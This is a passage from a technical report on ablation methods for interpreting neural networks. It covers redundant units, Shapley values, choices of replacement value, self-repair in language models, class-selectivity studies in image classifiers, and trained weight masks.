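Removing units one at a time cannot find the duplicates. Suppose the toy network had another unit, *k* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>), with no outgoing connections. On *a*, both *k* and *h*<sub>1</sub> have an activation of 1, and removing or slightly changing either one has no effect. Yet *k* is useless, while *h*<sub>1</sub> is one of the two units that keep *g* at zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that any score computed from a unit's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact network can give a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit the same value.

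### Suppressing several units

The obvious remedy is to suppress units in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. The digit network's 30 hidden units form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion groups in all. Experimenters therefore need a way to choose which groups to try first. For example, they could start with units that have similar activity across inputs, which would immediately pick out *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>.

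*Conditional Co-Ablation* suppresses a set of units that the experimenter already suspects, maps every other unit again, and ranks them by how much their effects have grown. With *h*<sub>1</sub> suppressed, the effect of *h*<sub>2</sub> on *a* grows from 0 to 2, while the effect of *k* stays at 0. The growth equals the sum of all interactions between a unit and the suppressed set, including those involving three or more units, so the experimenter doesn't have to test every combination. However, the method can only find backups for the set it starts from.

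In cumulative removal, the experimenter suppresses one unit after another without restoring any. A sudden drop after a run of harmless removals suggests redundancy, but which unit appears responsible depends on the order. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is suppressed first, its effect is 0 and that of *h*<sub>2</sub> is 2. Suppressing *h*<sub>2</sub> first swaps these values.

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging each unit's effect over every possible order of removal. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's reward fairly among its members. For a unit *i* in a set *N* of units, the value is

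*φ<sub>i</sub>* = (1/|*N*|) Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N* without *i*</sub> [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / C(|*N*| − 1, |*S*|)

where *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the units in *S* are intact, and C(|*N*| − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out *i*. The duplicates each have an effect of 0 in one order and 2 in the other, so they get one point each. The values always add up to the effect of removing the whole set, and interchangeable units get equal shares.

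The drawback of this fairness is that the two units get one point each in all three networks, as the last column of the table shows. Shapley values therefore show that a unit matters but not whether it has a substitute or needs a partner. The values also depend on which units take part. If *g* can be removed along with the duplicates, *h*<sub>1</sub> affects the logit only when it is removed after *h*<sub>2</sub> and before *g*. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so its value falls from 1 to 1/3.

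### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (another name for channels). They suppressed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. Averaging over every order is impossible with so many filters, so they sampled random orders and concentrated on the filters that might belong among the top 100. Removing about 10% of the filters at random broke the network, so they stopped going through each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero. The scores therefore mostly measure what a filter contributes while most of the network is still working.

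Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou then set aside the fifth of the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and looked for filters that served a single class, such as zebras or carousels. For each of the four classes they report, removing the top 40 filters severely damaged recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. Removing these filters did more damage than removing those chosen by testing one filter at a time, which is some evidence that interactions between filters matter in practice. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters reduced accuracy to 8%, compared with 40% when a gradient-based method chose the filters. Each class test used only 25 images, so the 8% for carousels represents two correctly classified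 images.

The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, but they also report using 3,000 random orders with fewer than 1,500 removals per order, which would give about a tenth of that. Even the lower figure is about 260 times the 17,217 passes needed to map single removals for one batch.

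### Zero and its alternatives

A suppressed unit still sends a value to later layers, and that value may have its own effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. A more serious objection is that zero can put later layers in states that never occurred in training. For example, removing both duplicates on *a* leaves *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> at zero with *g* at 1, a combination that occurs on neither *a* nor *b*. In a deep network, a large effect may then come from the unfamiliar state rather than from losing what the unit contributed.

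Li and Janson call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or creates a conflict that never arose in training. An experimenter who wants to know what a unit contributes wants to measure only deletion, but an inhibition effect includes both.

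A common alternative to zero is the unit's average activation, which keeps the signal reaching later layers at its usual level. If *a* and *b* are equally common, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> each average 0.5. Setting both to 0.5 on *a* gives *g* a weighted sum of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the logit for A stays at 2 and the joint effect disappears. On *b*, setting *h*<sub>1</sub> alone to 0.5 lowers *g* to 0.5 and raises the logit for A from 0 to 1. The map now has an entry for *h*<sub>1</sub> on *b*, where *h*<sub>1</sub> was inactive, which cannot happen with zero. The average also doesn't fully answer the objection to zero, because *h*<sub>1</sub> is 1 on *a* and 0 on *b* but never 0.5.

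Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. The unit then only takes values that occur in practice, but they carry information about the wrong input. The result also changes with each draw, so the experimenter has to average over many. When the experimenter suppresses several units together, the result also depends on whether their replacement values come from the same input. On *a*, the average joint effect of the duplicates is 1 if the values come from the same input and 0.5 if the experimenter draws them separately.

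Some experimenters choose the other input deliberately, such as the same sentence with different names. This counterfactual replacement keeps most of the activations consistent with one another. But it removes only the information that differs between the two inputs, and Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may be impossible to construct for some tasks.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

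*a*\* = argmin<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub>[*L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact network's output, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less expected damage than the best constant. If the value is drawn at random, the expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The best constant carries no more information about the input than zero, averages or resampled values do, so any extra damage they cause must be spoofing.

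The table shows how much each method lowers the logit for A in the toy network. The resampled results are averages over draws, with both duplicates taking their values from the same input in each draw.

| Replacement | *h*<sub>1</sub> alone, on *a* | *h*<sub>1</sub> alone, on *b* | Both, on *a* | Both, on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Resampled | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
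| Optimal constant | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

For *h*<sub>1</sub> alone, the optimal constant is zero, which does no damage because *h*<sub>2</sub> is still there. For the pair, the optimal constants add up to about 0.45. They keep the logit for A at 0.9 on both inputs, and the network still gets both answers right because *h*<sub>3</sub> distinguishes the inputs. Using the average instead makes the network answer A on *b*.

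For a map with one column per class, the replacement constant has to come from a mixture of classes, and its value depends on the mixture. If the experimenter picks the constant using class A alone, the best choice for *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is their usual activation on *a*, so suppressing them has no effect. An average taken within the class has the same problem.

Li and Janson tested their method on GPT-2 small, with the kind of two-name sentences Zhang and Nanda used. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their definition, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that of counterfactual replacement, which they consider the best of the earlier methods. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal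 ablation, about 0.83 for the average and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero. These correlations measure only agreement with counterfactual replacement, which has not itself been shown to be accurate.

No formula gives the best constant, so the experimenter must search for it separately for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms in language models, starts from the average and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Doing this for a map with thousands of rows takes considerable compute.

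### How much the choice matters in practice

Recent comparisons suggest that the largest effects persist when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested which mattered most for recalling facts. The same group ranked first with zeros, averages and swapped-in values.

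The choice of replacement value seems to matter even less when suppressing weights rather than activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, with either zeros or the average weight. The results were nearly the same because the average weight was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Using averages over single rows or columns made the generated text vary more.

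These results are consistent with those of Li and Janson, who compared the ranking of all the components, not just the top few. Many components have small effects, and spoofing can easily reorder them. The choice of replacement value also matters when the experimenter suppresses most of the network to test whether a few parts are sufficient, because every suppressed part then sends a replacement value. Li and Janson found that optimal constants did much less damage than the older methods in these tests too. But setting parts to zero doesn't always make the network fail. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) kept eight components at the position where a small language model makes its prediction and set all the others there to zero. The model still predicted the same next word, whereas it never did so in 115 predictions when the eight components were chosen at random.

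The replacement value can also affect which shortcut looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods did well with swapped-in values but much less well with zeros.

### Compensation by later layers

In the toy network, *h*<sub>2</sub> does the same thing whether or not *h*<sub>1</sub> is present. In language models, a later component may change its activity to partly compensate when an earlier one is missing. Researchers call this self-repair.

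In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. They could therefore measure a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They compared this with the total effect, which is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts (15 for each test) and let the later layers respond.

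For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. McGrath and colleagues then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off.

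In a second kind of compensation, later layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less when an earlier layer that supported that answer was missing. At the middle layers, the two kinds together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes and was almost all of the second kind.

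The second kind does not need a backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first component also removes the second's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. This drop accurately measures the first component's net effect but understates its direct effect, which is *x*.

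Dropout may contribute to compensation, since it trains a network to work with units missing. Ghorbani and Zou found that a network trained with dropout withstood the removal of important filters better than one trained without it. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without any dropout and still compensated, so compensation must have other causes as well.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, rather than whole layers, on ordinary text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was partial and erratic. For the same head, later components might restore almost none of the lost effect on one word and more than all of it on the next. This is another reason to keep the effects on individual inputs as well as the class average.

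Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing the logits, these models divide the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but it may also shrink the divisor. If this scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69 and the loss looks like 0.31. At 6%, the logit rises to 10.07, and removing a helpful head appears to help. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough. Replacing the head's output with zero changes the size of the total most, so they advise using another replacement value or holding the divisor fixed.

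Rescaling can't explain everything. In the task with two names, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and earlier research identified eight others as backups. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

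This case also tests the method of mapping a network again with some units suppressed. Given a backup and another head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. Guessing would give 50%. Holding the divisor fixed raised the figure to 98%. When the experiment first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage is done. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Across twelve other tests, the method's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair.

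Some apparent repair may come from cancellation between layers that also happens in an undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added. This happens on nearly every word, and the cancellation grows with the size of the earlier layer's output. Removing a layer from such a model would also remove the cancellation, so the effect of removal would look smaller than the layer's direct contribution. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup heads.

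## What removing units revealed in image classifiers and language models

Researchers learned much of what they know about removing single units by studying image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2016. They disagreed about whether a network relies more on units that respond almost only to one class of image than on other units. In 2018 one group found that it does not. A second group ran nearly the same experiment and found units whose removal badly damaged the recognition of particular classes.

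### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class, using an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>other</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>other</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>other</sub> is its average activation across the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one. A unit in the digit network that averages 8 on fours and 2 on the other digits has an index of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6.

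The index describes how a unit responds to inputs, which may not show whether the network relies on that unit. In the toy network with inputs *a* and *b*, every hidden unit is active on one input and inactive on the other, so they all have an index of 1. Yet removing *h*<sub>1</sub> changes nothing, while removing *g* makes the network give the wrong answer on *b*.

Morcos and colleagues studied how the two properties relate in trained networks by setting one unit at a time to zero in three image classifiers. The first classified handwritten digits, the second classified small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, and the third was a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the last two, a "unit" was a whole channel. They recorded the change in the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, over test images from all classes together.

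In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth may also explain part of the correlation across all layers, since selectivity rises from layer to layer while removing units from early layers does more damage.

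Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and warned that studying networks through such units could be misleading. They acknowledged as a weakness that the index is low for a unit carrying a little information about every class. It is also low for a unit with a clear meaning that covers many classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, half of them animals, a unit equally active on every animal and silent on everything else would have an index of only 0.33. They therefore repeated the tests with mutual information, which takes into account how well a unit distinguishes several classes, and got similar results.

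They chose zero as the replacement value because setting channels to their average activation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Zero is a common activation in ReLU networks, so it is probably less disruptive there than in a language model.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

Later the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy and also measured the loss in each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

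These losses barely show in the overall score because it is an average over 365 classes. Its fall of 0.2 points means a net loss of about 73 points summed across the classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for roughly half of that, allowing for rounding.

More than half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed, though overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point for every unit. The largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls, after the removal of a unit that responds to falling water. Accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit sensitive to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering.

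Zhou and colleagues then found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class. So Morcos and colleagues were right that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but wrong to suspect that selective units might be of little interest.

The drop for the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 drops, and the largest of many measurements tends to be high partly by chance. Each scene class had 200 test images, so one image changes the class's accuracy by half a percentage point. ImageNet had 50 per class, so one image changes it by 2 points. Chance could therefore explain some drops of a few points, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop of 23 or 50.

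Averaging over classes can even reverse the sign of an effect. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted units one at a time from the 4,096-unit fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper image classifier. Deleting a unit usually raised the loss slightly, but deleting some of the selective units lowered it. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer but only −0.09 in its second, and VGG-19 showed the same pattern.

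Kanda and colleagues considered two explanations. The selective units might be useless, or they might help their own category while slightly hurting all the others. They tested these on the 597 units in AlexNet's first fully connected layer that were more selective than the median and whose deletion improved the network. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss on images from its preferred category and lowered it on the other 999 categories. Both changes were tiny, but almost every image belongs to the other categories, so the total loss fell. When they deleted many units at once and varied the mix that remained, the networks with both selective and unselective units did best.

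The test images were the five in each category that the networks recognised best. This choice probably makes the effects of removing units smaller than they would be on ordinary images, because a network can lose some evidence for an obvious example without changing its answer.

The digit network described at the start of this report shows the same variety on a small scale. Meyes and colleagues removed each of the 20 units in its first hidden layer and recorded the accuracy for every digit:

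| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Ones, fours, sevens and nines lose over 80 points each, and sixes and eights about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Fives *gain* 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | The damage falls mainly on ones, sixes and nines |
| 19 | 11.6 | The damage falls mainly on ones |
| 6 | 1.4 | No digit is much affected |

Removing a single unit from this network can nearly halve overall accuracy, which never happened in the larger networks. The layer has only 20 units, so each has to help recognise several digits. Unit 19 is the easiest to describe because it matters mostly for ones, while four digits depend on unit 12. Removing unit 3 improves accuracy on fives, perhaps because training led the network to misclassify some fives in exchange for recognising many more of the other digits.

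### The damaged class and the preferred class

If the class that activates a unit most were also the class whose accuracy falls most when the unit is removed, an experimenter could label the rows of a map by recording activations, without removing anything. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's activations predict which class its removal harms most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on the scene images from different random starting weights, and found the most harmed class for each unit in the last convolutional layer. They then trained a simple statistical model on the units of three copies to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and tested it on the units of the other two.

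The prediction was right for 38.1% of units. Accuracy was 38.3% when predicting from the correlation between a unit's activation and each class's probability, and 38.7% when predicting from the visual concepts that the unit detects. All three methods did far better than guessing among 365 classes, but combining them raised accuracy only to 39.1%.

One reason may be that removing a unit lowers accuracy most for classes with few other identifying features. Beds appear in both bedrooms and youth hostels, and a bed detector may well be more active on bedrooms. But a bedroom may also contain a wardrobe or a bedside lamp that helps the network identify it, while a youth hostel may have little except its beds. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

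*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reached a similar conclusion by comparing three measures of every unit in three small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. The measures were how active the unit was on a class, how selective it was, and how selective its *removal effect* was, calculated by putting changes in accuracy into the selectivity formula instead of activations. The study then arranged the units on a chart so that those with similar activity lay close together, and coloured them by each measure in turn. Each colouring highlighted different clusters. A unit could be highly selective for a class without being among the most active on it, and neither property reliably predicted the effect of removing the unit.

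The number of units whose removal affected a given class most selectively also varied. In the clothing network, it was almost three times as high for one class as for another. Visual similarity did not explain such patterns well, since classes that looked alike did not necessarily depend on the same units.

A unit's incoming weights partly indicate how important it is overall, but not which class it serves. Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute values of each unit's weights and found that removing units with larger totals did more damage, both overall and to the worst-hit class. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit networks from different starting weights and compared each unit's incoming weights before and after training. Across the 400 first-layer units, those whose weights had changed most tended to matter most. Measuring weights requires no test images, so it could help an experimenter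 decide which units of a large network to remove first.

In the same 20 networks, little of a map made for one network applied to another. On average, a few units in each network mattered a great deal for ones and fours, while the damage to twos was spread more evenly across units. But individual networks often differed from this average.

### Removing the units that serve one class

If single units matter for particular classes, removing the few units most important to one class should destroy the network's recognition of that class and spare the rest. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each kind of scene, they removed one unit at a time and ranked the units by how much each removal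 reduced the network's ability to tell that scene from all the others. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removing groups on new images, so that a unit ranked high by luck would not inflate the result.

The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, removing the snow unit alone costs the class 9 to 10 points. Removing larger groups had these effects:

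| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Naming the right scene out of 365 (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the top 20 units, the network can barely tell a ski resort from any other scene, yet it names scenes in general almost as well as before. The last row shows a test of whether those 20 units are sufficient on their own. With only them left in the layer, the network loses nearly all its ability to name scenes but can still tell whether an image shows a ski resort. The other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 units most important to a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy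 from its original level by an average of only 3.6 points.

The tasks in the two columns differ greatly in difficulty. Deciding whether an image shows a ski resort requires much less information than choosing among 365 scenes, which is partly why 20 units are enough. Those units are also enough only when combined with all the earlier layers, which Bau and colleagues left intact.

The experiment also helps explain why class selectivity was such a poor guide. Bau and colleagues compared where each unit was active with where objects, materials and colours appeared in the images. The units that most closely matched one of these concepts were important to many scenes, while units important to one scene or none were harder to interpret. A unit that detects snow is useful for every snowy scene, so its class selectivity may be modest even though its meaning is obvious. Morcos and colleagues had left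 this possibility open because they measured selectivity for classes, not features such as snow.

Removing units one after another can also identify those most important for a class. Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen scene, then the next, and so on. On average, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. They seem to have used the same images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

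In the digit network, some pairs of units are redundant. Meyes and colleagues found that removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misread more than half of the sixes it still read correctly when either unit was removed alone. Removing two units can also raise accuracy by more than the two separate gains combined. Accuracy on fives rose by 3.14 points without unit 5, by 0.45 without unit 10, and by 5.16 without both.

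A group of units can also be chosen by what the units respond to, rather than by the effect of removing them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, whose lesions of face-selective units came up earlier, did this for faces, scenes, bodies and written words. The network had learned to tell images apart without labels, and the study added an output layer that sorted its final activations into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Silencing each group produced a list of 1,000 drops in performance, one for each class. The average correlation between the lists was 0.02, and the correlation between those for faces and scenes was −0.21. If the lesions had only weakened the network in general, the same fragile classes would have suffered each time and the lists would have been similar.

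Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees would have hidden.

### Random removals as a control

As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen units in succession, and accuracy on the chosen scene hardly changed.

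A subtler control compared removing single units with removing random mixtures of units. A layer's activations can be rewritten, without losing information, as the same number of mixtures, each combining a little of every unit. If the layer's information about classes were spread evenly over all possible mixtures, removing one mixture would do the same kind of damage as removing one unit. In AlexNet and in an 18-layer network of a newer design, removing a unit concentrated the damage more on the worst-hit class than removing a mixture did. Single units are therefore meaningful parts of these networks, and more than a convenient way to divide a layer.

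Randomly chosen control units should come from the same layer as the units under test. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from each convolutional layer of VGG-19, up to a quarter of the layer at a time. Two layers were far more sensitive than the rest, while removing a quarter of the filters from another had little effect. If the important units came from a sensitive layer and the random ones from anywhere in the network, the comparison would mostly show the difference between layers.

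The control also needs a separate result for each class, because removing random units lowers accuracy more for some classes than others. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* removed random groups of units many times and averaged the drops in accuracy. In its digit network, sevens lost the most accuracy and threes the least. In the other two networks, classes with more errors before any removal also tended to lose more accuracy, though this is weak evidence with only ten classes per network. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on sevens by 10 points may therefore be less specialized than one whose removal lowers accuracy on threes by 8.

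Experimenters can also remove units at random to study the network as a whole. Morcos and colleagues did this with networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. As units were removed, accuracy on the training images fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five most accurate on new images withstood removals better than the five least accurate. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Memorising examples seems to take up more of a network's units, so fewer can be removed without lowering its accuracy.

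### Changing selectivity during training

Removing units shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop selective units, since one trained differently might have performed the same task without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out this limitation in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* and add that redundancy can hide the importance of a property.

They changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

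loss = classification error − *αS*

*S* is the average selectivity of the network's units. Besides reducing error, training lowers *S* when *α* is negative and raises it when *α* is positive. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each value of *α*.

An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below it only at about 0.10. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

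The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the index would not detect. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations they could find, and these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Some class information close to the output may therefore have survived in a different form.

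These results are compatible with the class-by-class damage that Zhou and colleagues found, because a network trained in the usual way may depend on its bed detector even though another network can recognise bedrooms without one.

Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed a random quarter of the filters in one of VGG-19's two most sensitive layers, retraining the later part of the network each time. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the retrained network came within 4 percentage points of its original top-five accuracy, which is how often the right class is among its five best guesses. This suggests that the network could learn to work without filters it had relied on.

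Common training techniques also change how concentrated the effects in a map are. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made single units less selective in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, and made the networks less affected by removing units. Zhou and colleagues found that applying dropout to whole channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced how much removing any one of them could harm recognition of a class, but made removals in the layer before it more damaging. A map of the last layer alone would look almost blank, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network had no specialised units.

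### Language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the experimenter has to decide what the columns of the map stand for, such as topics, grammatical features or languages. The usual first step is to look for units that respond to the chosen property. Feucht and Bau describe a method by Wes Gurnee and colleagues that trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from the activity of only a few units. If a probe restricted to one unit succeeds, that unit responds to the property. The method found single units in the middle layers that respond to Python code. It also found units in early layers that respond to many unrelated sequences of words, so the row for such a unit could have entries in unrelated columns.

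A successful probe shows only that a unit responds. Early removal experiments gave mixed results, which Leavitt and Morcos found hard to reconcile. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) reported that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a text is positive or negative, the effects were ambiguous.

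Languages are convenient to compare because the same measurement, how well the model predicts the next word, applies to all of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, recorded how often each unit in models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM was active on text in different languages. They selected the small share of units that were active mostly on one or a few languages. Many of these units were in the first and last layers. Switching off the units for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, and generally affected its predictions in other languages less.

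The losses in the other languages serve as a first control, since general damage to the model would show up in every language. Random removals are still needed, because a language with little training text may be fragile, as sevens were in the digit network, and lose more than the others whichever units are removed. The experimenter can check this by removing the same number of random units from the same layers and comparing the losses in each language.

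## Learning which sets of weights serve a class or task

Like units, weights can stand in for one another, and testing one weight at a time misses those that do. In the toy network, the four weights through the duplicates *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> each have an inhibition effect of zero on inputs *a* and *b*. Testing every set is even less practical for weights than for units, since the digit network's 15,980 weights form 2<sup>15,980</sup> sets, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

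The alternative is to find the set by training a weight mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep. The experimenter freezes the trained network and trains the mask to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performs a chosen task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a method of this kind in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find out whether ordinary networks form modules, meaning sets of weights that each perform a particular function, and whether a network reuses a module when it needs the same function twice.

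They looked for sets of weights rather than units because two functions can pass through the same unit without sharing any of its weights. They regard units as only "wires" that carry information, while the weights do the computing. For example, removing unit 12 of the digit network makes it worse at ones, fours, sevens and nines, but doesn't show whether these digits use the same incoming weights. Each of those weights connects the unit to a different pixel, so ones might activate it through some weights and sevens through others.

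### Training a mask

The method learns one number *l<sub>i</sub>* for each weight. Csordás and colleagues call it a logit, though it has nothing to do with the scores for classes. It sets the probability of keeping the weight, σ(*l<sub>i</sub>*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup>). Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. Each training step then goes as follows:

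1. Draw a mask at random, keeping each weight with its current probability.
2. Multiply each frozen weight by its entry in the mask, and run a batch of examples from the chosen task.
3. Measure the error and add a penalty, *α* Σ *l<sub>i</sub>*, which grows with the logits. (This *α* is the strength of the penalty, not the multiplier from the first example.)
4. Adjust the logits to lower the total, leaving the weights alone.

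After the last step, the experimenter keeps every weight whose probability is above one half and removes the rest.

The mask contains only zeros and ones because training could otherwise rescale the weights until the network computed something new. But this makes the mask hard to train. Training depends on how the error responds to a slight change in each logit, and a slight change usually leaves the mask exactly as it was. The method therefore computes a smooth value first:

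*s<sub>i</sub>* = σ(*l<sub>i</sub>* − log(log *U*<sub>1</sub> / log *U*<sub>2</sub>))

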